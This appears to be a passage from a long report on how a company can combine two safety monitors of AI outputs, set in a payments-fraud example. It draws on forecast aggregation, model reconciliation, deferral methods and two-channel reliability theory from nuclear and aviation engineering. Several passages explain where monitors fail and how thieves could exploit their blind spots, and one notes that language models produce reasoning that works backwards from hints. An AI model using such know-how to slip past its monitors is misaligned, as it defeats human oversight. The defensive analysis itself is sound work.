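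The coins also make Ranjan and Gneiting's result easy to check. Suppose the forecasters watch separate flips, and one sees a head and the other a tail. The tail proves that the coin is fair, so the true chance is zero, but the forecasts are 2/3 and 0, which average to 1/3. After two heads the average is 2/3, but the true chance is 4/5. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet their average is too close to 1/2 in both cases. Averaging log-odds gives the correct answer in the mixed case, because a forecast of zero overrides the other forecast, but it still gives 2/3 after two heads.

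Satopää and colleagues generalise this with a model in which the sum of many small pieces of evidence, some positive and some negative, determines whether an event happens. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence and each estimate a 70% chance. The model implies a combined forecast of 70% if they saw the same pieces, about 77% if half of what each saw was shared, and about 92% if they shared none. The less evidence two forecasters share, the further their average should move toward 0 or 1, an adjustment known as extremizing.

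Satopää and colleagues prove that when forecasters have different amounts of evidence, their average forecast (taken on a scale close to log-odds) is more likely than not to need extremizing, but in some cases extremizing makes it worse. Simple averages also have a good record. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1993 comparison in which simple averages seemed to do at least as well as more elaborate methods.

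Safety monitoring needs one more correction because the model of Satopää and colleagues starts from a 50% chance of the event, whereas the base rate in the running example is 0.1%. Suppose A and B each give a payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent, based on entirely separate evidence. Each has raised the odds of fraud from 1:999 to 1:19, a factor of about 53. Together they raise the odds by 53 × 53, to almost 3:1, or a 73% chance of fraud. Either kind of average gives 5%, and pushing that toward the nearest extreme, 0%, would lower it. The correction has to move the average away from the base rate, which here means upward.

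If the company has enough labelled cases, it can fit a small statistical model to both scores together instead of choosing a formula. Fitting the model to the data accounts for overlap by giving little weight to a score that repeats information already in the other. This requires a fair number of unsafe cases, and any flaws in the scores carry over to the model's output.

### When past calibration no longer holds

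All of these methods assume that the scores are calibrated. A company can only measure calibration on outputs it has already seen, but monitors matter most for new kinds of output.

Because A caught only 19% of the new type of fraud described earlier, a flag from B alone justified a block at a much lower cost ratio as those frauds spread. The same could happen if a supplier started sending invoices written by an AI agent and A missed most of the frauds among them.

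A's scores on these invoices may look as confident as before, but the company trusted that confidence because of A's track record on other inputs, so it is no longer a reason to favor A over B. B's rates may have changed too, but a clerk can check whether comparing the invoice with the order still makes sense in the new format, while nobody can check A without waiting for outcomes.

Recent evidence on confidence under changed conditions comes from outside safety monitoring. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied systems that act only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold is meant to make the remaining decisions more accurate, but Doku proves that this is guaranteed only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it.

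The condition held up well when uncertainty came mainly from a shortage of data, for instance about a new user. It failed when conditions had changed since the training data were collected. Doku trained on older film ratings, tested on later ones, and measured confidence by the number of past observations. As the threshold rose, accuracy fell at three steps, which was no better than withholding predictions at random. Measuring confidence by the disagreement among several models, or taking account of how recent the data were, reduced the failures to one or two. Moving the threshold could not fix the problem, because the scores no longer ranked the cases correctly.

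Doku also tested classifiers that look for exceptional cases, where the main system is likely to be badly wrong. Their AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on later data, though some of that drop may be overfitting. Film ratings also differ greatly from fraud, and nobody was trying to deceive the recommender. Still, the result on past observations is relevant to monitor A, because a long history of similar-looking payments would make a classifier confident about a new kind of fraud.

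### Correcting two models against outcomes

Combining two scores leaves both monitors unchanged. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) introduces a different approach, a procedure called Reconcile, which treats each disagreement as evidence that at least one monitor is wrong and uses outcomes to find out which. It takes two models that give probabilities, a margin *ε* above which a difference counts as a disagreement, and the share *α* of cases on which the user will tolerate disagreement.

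1. Collect the cases on which the two probabilities differ by more than *ε*. If they make up less than *α* of all cases, stop.
2. Split them into those where the first model is higher and those where the second is higher.
3. In each group, compare each model's average probability with the share of cases that turned out to be unsafe.
4. Find the largest error, counting both its size and the size of the group, and shift that model's probabilities for the whole group by the amount of the error.
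5. Return to the first step with the corrected model.

Suppose A gives a 2% chance of fraud to each of 2,000 payments and B gives 30%. Investigators find that 6% were fraudulent. B is off by 24 percentage points and A by 4, so the procedure lowers B's figure for the group to 6%. The two figures are then 4 points apart, which no longer counts as a disagreement if the margin is 10 points.

Within a group, one model's score is always higher than the other's by more than *ε*, so their average scores also differ by more than *ε*. At least one model's average must therefore differ from the true frequency by more than *ε*/2. This argument doesn't require knowing the true probability for any single payment, which can't be measured because each payment happens only once.

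Roth and colleagues measure progress by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0. A lower score is better. Every correction reduces the corrected model's score by at least *αε*²/16. Since scores can't fall below zero, the procedure stops after at most 16(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(*αε*²) corrections, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the starting scores. At the end, both models are at least as accurate as before, and they disagree on less than a fraction *α* of the cases.

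Roth and colleagues stress that the guarantee is about agreement, and that models can agree and still be wrong. They imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. Perhaps every day has a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps someone fixed the rainy days at random before time began. If forecasters have only the date to go on, no record of past weather can distinguish these possibilities, and two models that both give 50% would have nothing to reconcile.

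Roth and colleagues suggest referring the cases still in dispute at the end to a panel of experts, which is practical because such cases are few. Another option is to give the person concerned the benefit of the doubt.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. They set the margin at 20 percentage points and the tolerated share at 5%. The procedure finished in one to seven rounds, although the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands. Disagreement nearly always fell to zero, and accuracy improved.

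Reconcile merged a whole set of models better than majority voting or picking a model at random, but plain averaging of the predictions beat it by 0.13 on the squared-error score. When Behzad and colleagues replaced some of the models with random guessers, two or three were enough to make majority voting inaccurate, while Reconcile stayed accurate as long as one good model remained.

That robustness is attractive for a company with one strong monitor and one weak one. Behzad and colleagues also prove that both corrected models end up with a Brier score at most 4*ε* + 3*α* above the better model's starting score. With their settings, that margin is 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1, so the reassurance comes almost entirely from the experiments.

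Reconcile suits the running example badly because unsafe outputs are rare. If the company tolerates disagreement on 1% of its 100,000 outputs, the procedure leaves 1,000 unresolved, ten times the number of unsafe outputs. Those 1,000 could include every fraud. The margin also has to be very small, since the decision at a cost ratio of 1,500 depends on telling 0.06% from 0.10%.

Both requirements increase the amount of data needed, and the outcomes must not have been used to train either model. Roth and colleagues put the number of labelled cases at around 1/(*α*³*ε*²), ignoring constants and logarithms. This is 200,000 for the settings of Behzad and colleagues, and ten billion for a tolerated share of 1% and a margin of one percentage point. These are worst-case figures. The experiments worked with far fewer cases, but their outcomes were much more common than one in a thousand. A payment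 the company has stopped also yields no outcome unless someone investigates it.

Using an opaque model to correct a transparent one also makes the result less transparent. In the example with 2,000 payments, the correction to B applies wherever A's probability is much lower than B's, so nobody can work out B's corrected figure without first knowing A's. The points table is still readable, but the verdict now depends partly on an opaque score.

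Du, Ngo and Wu (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Two models can agree closely on the probability and still call for opposite decisions. If the threshold for stopping an output is 0.067%, an estimate of 0.05% from A releases it and an estimate of 0.09% from B stops it, even though the gap is too small to count as a disagreement under any realistic margin.

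Reconcile can even make decisions worse while making probabilities better. Du and colleagues prove this with a constructed example. In one instance of it, two types of patient are equally common, the first never ill and the second always ill, and a hospital treats anyone whose probability of illness is above 50%.

| | Healthy type | Ill type | Share of patients wrongly handled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
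| Model 1 before | 45% | 35% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Model 1 after Reconcile | 55% | 45% | 100% |

Model 1's probabilities average 40%, but half the patients are ill, so Reconcile raises every probability by ten percentage points. Model 1's Brier score improves, and the two models now agree exactly. But the healthy patients' probabilities are now above the threshold and the ill patients' are still below it, so the hospital makes the wrong decision for every patient.

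Du and colleagues propose an alternative, ReDCal, which collects the cases where the models recommend different actions and at least one model predicts a substantial difference in loss between those actions. It corrects the model whose estimate of that difference is less accurate, then recalibrates that model separately for each action it recommends. The resulting models seldom recommend different actions, and following them increases losses by at most a small amount that the user can set.

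In tests on photographs and images of skin lesions, ReDCal reduced losses more than Reconcile did. The photograph test used random numbers as costs, so it shows that the method can handle many cost structures but not how much a hospital or a payments company would gain. Unlike Reconcile, ReDCal also requires the company to state its costs in advance.

### Letting a readable rule decide the cases it can handle

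A company can divide the cases between the two monitors instead of correcting both. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) train small decision trees to handle some cases and pass on the rest. An ordinary decision tree reaches a verdict through a short series of yes-or-no questions. In a defer tree, some series of answers lead to a second small tree instead of a verdict. The second tree can also pass cases on, and an opaque model handles whatever is left.

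Training balances penalties for each wrong answer, each extra question in the trees, and each case sent to the opaque model. A tree therefore keeps a case when it can match the opaque model with a few questions, and sends it on when the gain in accuracy is worth the penalty.

Heile and colleagues compared these trees with XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the results of many trees and is too complicated to read. The table gives accuracy on four of their datasets when at most a quarter of cases go to the opaque model.

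| Dataset | Readable tree alone | Defer trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Spambase | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On the first three datasets, the combination recovers most or all of what the readable tree loses, and on the fourth about half. Coming within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets required handing over about 40% of the trees' cases. No earlier method of this kind came that close without handing over most cases.

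With this arrangement the two models never give conflicting answers, because only one answers each case. But the readable trees keep the easy cases. Heile and colleagues found that the opaque model's error rate on the cases it received could be more than ten times the trees' error rate on the cases they kept. People would therefore get reasons for routine verdicts but not for most of the verdicts they are likely to dispute.

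A company would have to adapt the method before using it on the running example. Releasing every payment would be 99.9% accurate, so accuracy is a useless training target, and each miss would have to count many times. A thief could also learn from the trees which payments the classifier never examines. The company could avoid that by running A on every payment and using the tree only to explain verdicts on which the two agree, but this would bring back the discordant cases.

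### Learning when to trust a diagnostic system

Hospitals have tried a similar division of labour between an opaque system and a doctor. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, presents CoDoC. CoDoC uses only a diagnostic system's confidence score to decide whether to accept the system's verdict or leave the case to clinicians.

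CoDoC learns from past cases that have a score from the diagnostic system, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. For each level of the score, it estimates how often the diagnostic system and the clinicians were right about patients with and without the disease. A setting determines how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. CoDoC then hands over to clinicians the cases in the range of scores where clinicians did better. It smooths the estimates because, with few confirmed cases, many cut-offs would fit the past cases equally well but only some would work on new patients.

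The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had breast cancer. In the UK two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle a disagreement. This process caught 67.6% of the cancers with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. CoDoC, passing its doubtful cases to the same process, caught 68.3% with a false alarm rate of 3.1%. The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. (The abstract puts the reduction in false alarms at 25%, but these rates imply about 20%.)

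In a US test with a different diagnostic system, single readers had a false alarm rate of 15.5%, and CoDoC lowered it to 9.1% while catching the same share of cancers. The test included only about 30 cancers, so it is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same.

The tuberculosis results are the most relevant to monitors A and B. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and all five outperformed the radiologists. For three of them, handing some cases to the radiologists reduced the false alarm rate by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without losing sensitivity. A weaker judge can therefore improve a stronger one's results when the company knows where the stronger one is unreliable.

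CoDoC brought no improvement for the two best systems. Dvijotham and colleagues then allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores and let it learn from the test cases themselves. Even with these advantages, it barely helped. For those two systems, no rule based on the score alone could have gained much from the radiologists. A company can run the same check on its own monitors before it builds anything.

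*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied the same idea to staging liver disease from CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Dividing the cases between them cut the number radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC under changed conditions, applying a mammography system to patients from a US population that was new to it. The system's performance dropped, and it caught 48.3% of the cancers, compared with 50.0% for the clinicians there. After CoDoC had learned from local cases, the combination of system and clinicians caught 56.9%, with a false alarm rate close to the clinicians'. Because the improvement depended on those local cases, it shows that the division of labour can be relearned with little effort,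 but not that it would carry over without relearning.

All these mammography and tuberculosis results come from replaying historical records, so no clinician knew that CoDoC had selected the case. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies.

For the payments company, the main weakness is that CoDoC uses A's score alone to choose the judge. If a new kind of fraud gets a confidently low score, the clerk never sees the case and any disagreement goes unnoticed. Running B on every output costs little and could catch some of these frauds. The company could also send the clerk a random sample of the payments with A's most confident scores, which would slowly supply the outcomes needed to detect a change in A's calibration.

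## Safety engineering: when a simple channel may overrule a complex one

A company can estimate a monitor's error rates only if it sees enough errors. Engineers who build protection systems for reactors and aircraft often can't do this, because the failures that worry them are too rare. Their argument for letting a simple component overrule a complex one relies instead on the chance that the simple one has no faults.

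*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the strongest formal version of this argument. It grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Two systems at Sizewell B can shut the reactor down. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its backup equipment. Nobody thought that so much software could plausibly be free of mistakes, so the target was for it to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down).

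The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. It is simple enough that engineers might have been able to argue that its design contained no faults. Under the either-can-block rule, either system can shut the reactor down by itself, and neither can cancel a shutdown the other has started. Littlewood and Rushby call the two systems channels and label the complex one A and the simple one B, as in the running example.

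### Why two good channels can fail together

Suppose each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one demand in a million. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose each channel independently fails on a tenth of the hardest 1% of demands and never fails on the rest. Each still fails on one demand in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent across all demands.

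In general, the chance that both fail is

*pq* + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where *p* and *q* are the overall failure probabilities of the two channels. The last term is a covariance, which is positive when the channels tend to find the same demands hard.

Having separate teams build the channels does not make this term zero. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, in which different people independently wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures to common design strategies, similar habits of reasoning, and ambiguous specifications that people misread in the same way.

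In the example, two channels are still ten times better than one. But nobody can calculate this factor for a particular pair of channels without the covariance, which engineers seldom know. The payments company has the same problem when it tries to work out how many of A's misses B would catch.

### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether B can fail at all, instead of how often. They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. A perfect channel differs from a correct one, which matches a written specification, because the specification may be wrong.

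Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand and p_B the chance that B is not perfect. The argument has four steps.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
4. B either has a fault or doesn't, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about whether B has a fault, so the two probabilities multiply.

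The chance that the system fails on a random demand is therefore at most

p_A × p_B.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the last step with two urns. In the first, each ball is a demand that could arise, and it is black if A fails on that demand. In the second, each ball is a program that B's developers might have produced, and it is black if the program is flawed. The colour of a ball drawn from one urn doesn't affect the colour of a ball drawn from the other. Hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation, because the third step already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

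In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and evidence about one can change people's estimate of the other. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system was for, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into a separate term *C*, the probability of a problem that defeats both channels at once. The bound becomes

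*C* + (1 − *C*) × p_A × p_B.

In their worked example, A fails on one demand in 1,000, B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and *C* is one in 100,000. The product of the first two is also one in 100,000, and adding *C* gives a bound, so the system fails on at most about one demand in 50,000. That is 50 times better than A alone, and engineers need to be only 99% sure that B is perfect. Cutting B's chance of imperfection a hundredfold would only roughly halve the bound, because *C* would then account for nearly all of it.

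The figure is an average over two very different situations, and a company that installs one such rule will be in one or the other. There is a 99% chance that B works every time, and a 1% chance that it has a fault, in which case the system might be no better than A alone.

The multiplication is sound, but its weak point is p_B, which is an expert's opinion. Evidence for a low value can come from a precise statement of what B must do, a machine-checked proof that it does so, and failure-free tests. One failure in these final tests would invalidate the claim. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assigning such probabilities, and they chose 1% as a cautious illustration.

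### A monitor that can only raise an alarm

The bound so far covers only failures of omission, in which the system doesn't act when it should. Letting B act alone adds a source of failures of commission, in which the system acts when it shouldn't, such as a needless shutdown. For a safety monitor, the first kind of failure is a miss and the second is a false alarm.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to a design in which only one channel does the work and the other monitors it. The monitor can only raise an alarm, which leads a larger system to intervene. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes that such monitors are common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and discusses using them with machine-learning components that are hard to check in advance. In the payment example, the AI agent would be the working channel.

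The bounds have the same form as before, but they are now rates over time:

missed failures ≤ M₁ + F × p₁

false alarms ≤ M₂ + f × p₂.

Here F is the rate at which the working channel fails, and p₁ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. The chance that it has a fault that could cause false alarms is p₂, and f is how often it would raise them if it did. M₁ and M₂ cover errors that come from mechanisms both channels share, such as a sensor. If a missed failure costs c₁ and a false alarm costs c₂, the total risk is at most

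c₁ × (M₁ + F × p₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + f × p₂).

Suppose the purchasing agent would send ten payments a year, of $1,180 each, to accounts outside an approved register. A simple rule checks every payment against the register and has a 1% chance of a fault that lets some through. The agent and the rule read the register through the same database, and errors in it add one missed payment every ten years. The rule therefore reduces the expected number of missed payments from ten a year to at most 0.2. If the rule also has a 10% chance of a fault that would cause 50 false alarms a year, and database errors cause one more each year, the expected number of false alarms is six a year.

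At $11.80 per false alarm, the total is about $307 a year, compared with $11,800 without the rule. But if every alarm froze all the practice's payments for a day, a false alarm could cost more than about $1,900, the point above which the rule may lose more money than it saves.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that even a modest claim about misses, such as p₁ of one in 1,000, substantially reduces the risk. They suggest that when a false alarm is dangerous, p₂ might have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise one. A monitor can therefore be good enough to warn a person but not to intervene automatically.

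### The missing fuel warning on G-VATL

*Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007) describes a backup that had too little authority. On a flight from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005, two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks, one in charge and one in reserve. About three hours after take-off, the one in charge stopped controlling the pumps and valves and stopped sending warnings. The reserve computer did not take over, probably because earlier faults had left it with a lower health rating.

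For the next eight hours each engine drained its own feed tank. Engine 1 ran down over the Netherlands, and about 12 minutes later engine 4 began to lose power. Engine 4 recovered after the crew opened valves that let the engines share fuel. They landed in Amsterdam on three engines with almost 23 tonnes of fuel on board, much of which had been in the wrong tanks for most of the flight.

The aircraft had a separate backup pair of units that signalled low fuel directly from the tank sensors. Their signal would have come when engine 1's tank held between 704 and 840 kg. At the rate the tank was emptying, that was more than 20 minutes before the engine ran down. But the warning computers used this signal only if both main computers had failed. One of them was still sending data, so the crew got no warning.

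Littlewood and Rushby offer a plausible reason for this design. A working main computer had more sensor data than the backup and could judge fuel levels more accurately, so disregarding the backup would avoid false alarms. This is the "A always wins" rule with an exception for when A has failed. The rule is reasonable when both monitors work, but the aircraft's test of whether the main computers were working was too weak.

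The warning system treated the absence of a low-fuel warning from the main computers as a clearance, although they had never reported that there was enough fuel in the tank. A company that runs an opaque classifier could make the same mistake if it releases every output the classifier doesn't flag. It should instead require a message that the classifier has checked and cleared the output, and let B decide when no such message arrives. The classifier could still keep sending scores after it had stopped working properly, so the company would also need to test it regularly with known unsafe cases.

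Barnett recommended that the backup be able to trigger the warning whatever the state of the other systems. Airbus changed the design accordingly. The *Airworthiness Directive* (2006) from EASA, the European aviation regulator, required the new software and wiring by the end of 2007 and said that a missing low-fuel warning could lead to catastrophe.

The incident supports letting either channel raise a warning when a false alarm does little harm. Here, a false alarm would have led the pilots to look at the fuel display and follow a standard procedure. The incident does not show that the backup was generally more accurate than the main computers, or how many false alarms the old design had prevented. The backup could be imperfect and still useful, provided it worked when the main computers didn't.

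Even alarms that take little effort to handle cause problems if there are too many. Barnett found that crews could expect a fault message from the fuel computers on about half their flights. They had come to treat these messages as routine and were not concerned when one of the two computers failed to reset after take-off.

### The blank screens on Flight 903

A simple monitor had too much authority on American Airlines Flight 903. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) describes how the Airbus A300 went out of control near West Palm Beach, Florida, on 12 May 1997. It rolled steeply to both sides and dropped more than 3,000 feet. One passenger suffered serious injuries.

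The computers behind the main cockpit displays had a check for unreliable data. If the aircraft's roll angle appeared to change by more than 40 degrees per second, they reset themselves and ran a test. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the captain said that the displays disappeared for two to three seconds, leaving the pilots with only standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

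The check was easy to read and worked as its designers intended, so Littlewood and Rushby say that the monitor did not fail. The problem was the property it checked, since a very high roll rate can mean either bad data or an aircraft in serious trouble. Even a valid proof that the software applied the 40-degree limit correctly would not have helped the pilots.

For this reason Littlewood and Rushby do not extend the idea of perfection to the match between a property and the danger it stands for. That match is better in some cases than in others, so engineers have to measure its reliability, as they would for channel A. On Flight 903 the match was poor and a false alarm was dangerous, so Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably unsuitable there. The National Transportation Safety Board asked for a software change so that the displays would not reset while pilots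 were trying to regain control.

The loss of control had begun before the reset, so the reset did not cause it, and the pilots recovered. The case is also weak evidence against simple monitors in general, because much of the harm came from the automatic response. A small "check roll data" message would have been just as wrong but would have left the displays on. Similarly, if a company's payment rule often raises false flags, the company can have the rule send flagged payments to a clerk instead of freezing the account.

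Littlewood and Rushby also criticise the backup on G-VATL for checking whether an engine's tank was low on fuel, which is a late sign of trouble. They would have monitored whether the fuel was in the right tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and seemed unlikely to cause false alarms. They recommend taking such properties from the safety argument for the whole system, because the detailed requirements for each component often contain the mistakes that a monitor needs to catch.

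### What an AI monitor would need

The argument for a possibly perfect channel doesn't apply to monitor B in the running example. B misses 40% of unsafe outputs, so it is certainly imperfect, p_B is 1, and the bound is just A's own failure probability. B may still catch some of what A misses, but the company has to estimate how much from data, as it would for any other fallible monitor. B's readable grounds don't change this, because they help the argument only in so far as they let people establish that a monitor has no faults.

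A narrower rule could qualify, such as one that blocks every payment to an account outside a register that only the owner of the dental practice can edit. The failure to rule out is now exactly defined as a payment to an unregistered account going through. A programmer can write that condition in one line and try to prove that the code prevents it. If A misses 5% of such payments and the rule has a 1% chance of containing a fault, at most 0.05% of them get through on average, leaving aside problems that affect both A and the rule.

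This protection also holds up better against thieves. The theorem assumes random demands, but a thief looks for payments that A will miss. Even a thief who gets past A every time can only raise p_A to 1, which leaves a bound of 1%. But if the rule has a fault, a thief who finds it can exploit it repeatedly.

The drawback is that the rule covers only a narrow range of unsafe payments. Suppose a fifth of unsafe payments go to unregistered accounts and A misses 5% of every kind. Adding the rule lowers the share of all unsafe payments that get through from 5% to about 4%. Those that still get through satisfy the rule, including payments for orders that an attacker planted.

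*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states the underlying limit formally. A guard, meaning a check that accepts or rejects an action, bases its decision on only some of the facts about the world. A sound guard may accept an action only if the action would be acceptable in every possible situation where those facts are the same. A rule that checks only the payee, the amount and the order can't distinguish a genuine order from a planted one, so a sound version would have to block both. To release genuine orders safely, it needs another fact, such as confirmation from the person who wanted the supplies.

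Some limits on AI agents are easy to state exactly, such as which accounts they may pay, which files they may delete or how much they may spend, but nobody has a definition of a manipulative message exact enough for a program to check. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) draws the same distinction. Where engineers have a clear safety specification, a monitor can raise an alarm when the system violates it. Where they have only examples, the monitor has to predict from them whether a new input is safe, which is a statistical judgement like channel A's. The paper also considers a neural network by itself unlikely to achieve possible perfection, given how many ways attackers have found to fool such networks.

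For a similar design, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, because it could make their behaviour impossible to verify. By this standard, a payment rule that relies on a trained model's risk score would not qualify as a guard.

A language model's written reasoning is much further from qualifying. Barez and colleagues reported that models have produced sound-looking derivations that worked backwards from a hint, and a single known failure rules out a claim of perfection. Confirming one of the model's flags, such as a mismatched account number, gives the company no reason to let the model's other flags overrule A.

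The theorem can also justify letting B block what A has cleared, but not letting B release what A has flagged, because it concerns systems in which either channel can stop an output. If A flags a payment and the register rule clears it, even a perfect rule would not give the company grounds for releasing the payment. Whether B should be able to block outputs still depends on the false alarms it adds, as in the earlier cost tables.

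### Channels that are almost perfect

Perfection is hard to establish by testing. A long run without failures could mean that B has no faults, or that it has one that almost never causes a failure. Zhao and colleagues found in earlier work that, if an assessor starts with only a few rough beliefs about B, even an infinite run of successes may not justify more confidence that B is perfect.

They therefore propose a weaker standard. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failing on a demand is below some number *ε*, chosen to be so small that the channel will probably never fail in the system's lifetime. For example, a reactor might need its protection system twice a year for 50 years, or 100 times in all. For a 99% chance that the channel works every time, *ε* has to be about one in 10,000.

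If p_B now stands for the chance that B is not even quasi-perfect, the system's failure probability is at most

*ε* × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

The first term allows for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel. Setting *ε* to zero gives the original result.

In one of their examples, *ε* is one in ten million. The assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1%. The two 5% doubts add up to 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than about two demands in ten million.

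The assessor's remaining doubt includes the possibility that both channels are useless, so the worst-case average failure probability is about 5%. If the assessor can also be certain that p_A is at most one in 1,000 and p_B at most 10%, this average falls to about five in a million. A company would need good evidence for both limits before relying on the lower figure.

Unlike confidence in perfection, confidence in quasi-perfection grows with successful tests, but slowly. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an example loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, 6 of which had no failures in extensive testing. With *ε* at one in a million, the upper bound on the chance that B falls short of quasi-perfection was 78% after one successful test, 74% after 100,000, and about 0.014% after ten million.

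Showing that a monitor could catch every fraud in the running example would be similarly hard. If the 100 frauds occur every month, there will be 6,000 in five years. To have a 99% chance of catching them all, the monitor would need a miss rate of no more than about 1.7 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 1.8 million test frauds without a miss.

The tests would also have to resemble the cases the monitor will handle in use, and thieves can change those cases. A proof that the register rule blocks every unregistered account covers even payments nobody has thought to test.

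## Experiments with people who receive conflicting advice

When the monitors disagree, the usual answer is to ask a person. The cost tables for arbitration were calculated for a clerk who catches 90% of unsafe payments and errs independently of both monitors. In practice, the clerk would probably see both verdicts and B's reasons before deciding, and any of these could sway the decision. Most experiments on this question give a person one piece of advice, from a formula or an AI system, which may conflict with the person's own judgment. They are therefore indirect evidence about a clerk who has to choose between two monitors.

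### Formulas and broken legs

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgment with fixed formulas that use a few facts to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a parolee will reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all the studies he found. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Grove and colleagues (2000). Clinicians were more accurate than the formula in no more than 5% of the 136 studies it covered.

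The record in medical diagnosis is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few studies that compared the rules with doctors' judgment, and in those the rules were rarely better. Usually the method that missed fewer cases of disease also ruled out the disease in fewer patients, so the choice between them depended on the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. A company therefore can't assume that its classifier is better than its clerks just because formulas usually outperform clinicians.

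Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight and the professor then breaks a leg, anyone sensible would overrule the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. The injury is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that the professor won't go.

Most reasons for overruling a formula are much weaker. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer notices a warning sign that accompanies 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct answers. The sign is six times as common when the formula is wrong, but it appears in 60 errors and 90 correct answers. A reviewer who overrules the formula whenever the sign appears will correct 60 answers and spoil 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. For the reviewer to break even, the sign would have to be nine times as common among errors, or 99 times as common if the formula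 were right 99% of the time.

People who may overrule a formula usually do so too often, partly because they notice a real warning sign in the case in front of them but not the many other cases in which the same sign meant nothing. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, and that more of their corrections were wrong than right.

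The example treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If a miss is far worse, a fairly weak reason can justify stopping a payment that A has cleared, but releasing one that A has flagged takes a much stronger reason. Confirmation of the order by phone from the owner of the dental practice might be strong enough, but a clerk's impression that the invoice looks normal would not be.

### Pooling judgments that people make separately

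A company could combine several independent judgments instead of letting one person choose. Kurvers and colleagues (2016) tested this with more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer from earlier studies. According to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's summary of that work, a group outperformed its best member only if the doctors were about equally accurate. Otherwise, the best doctor alone did better. This held for groups of different sizes and for best members of different ability.

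Weaker members can outvote a better one, as with Shapley and Grofman's five judges. If three doctors err independently and are right 80%, 75% and 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 86% of the time, but if they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, it is right only 79% of the time.

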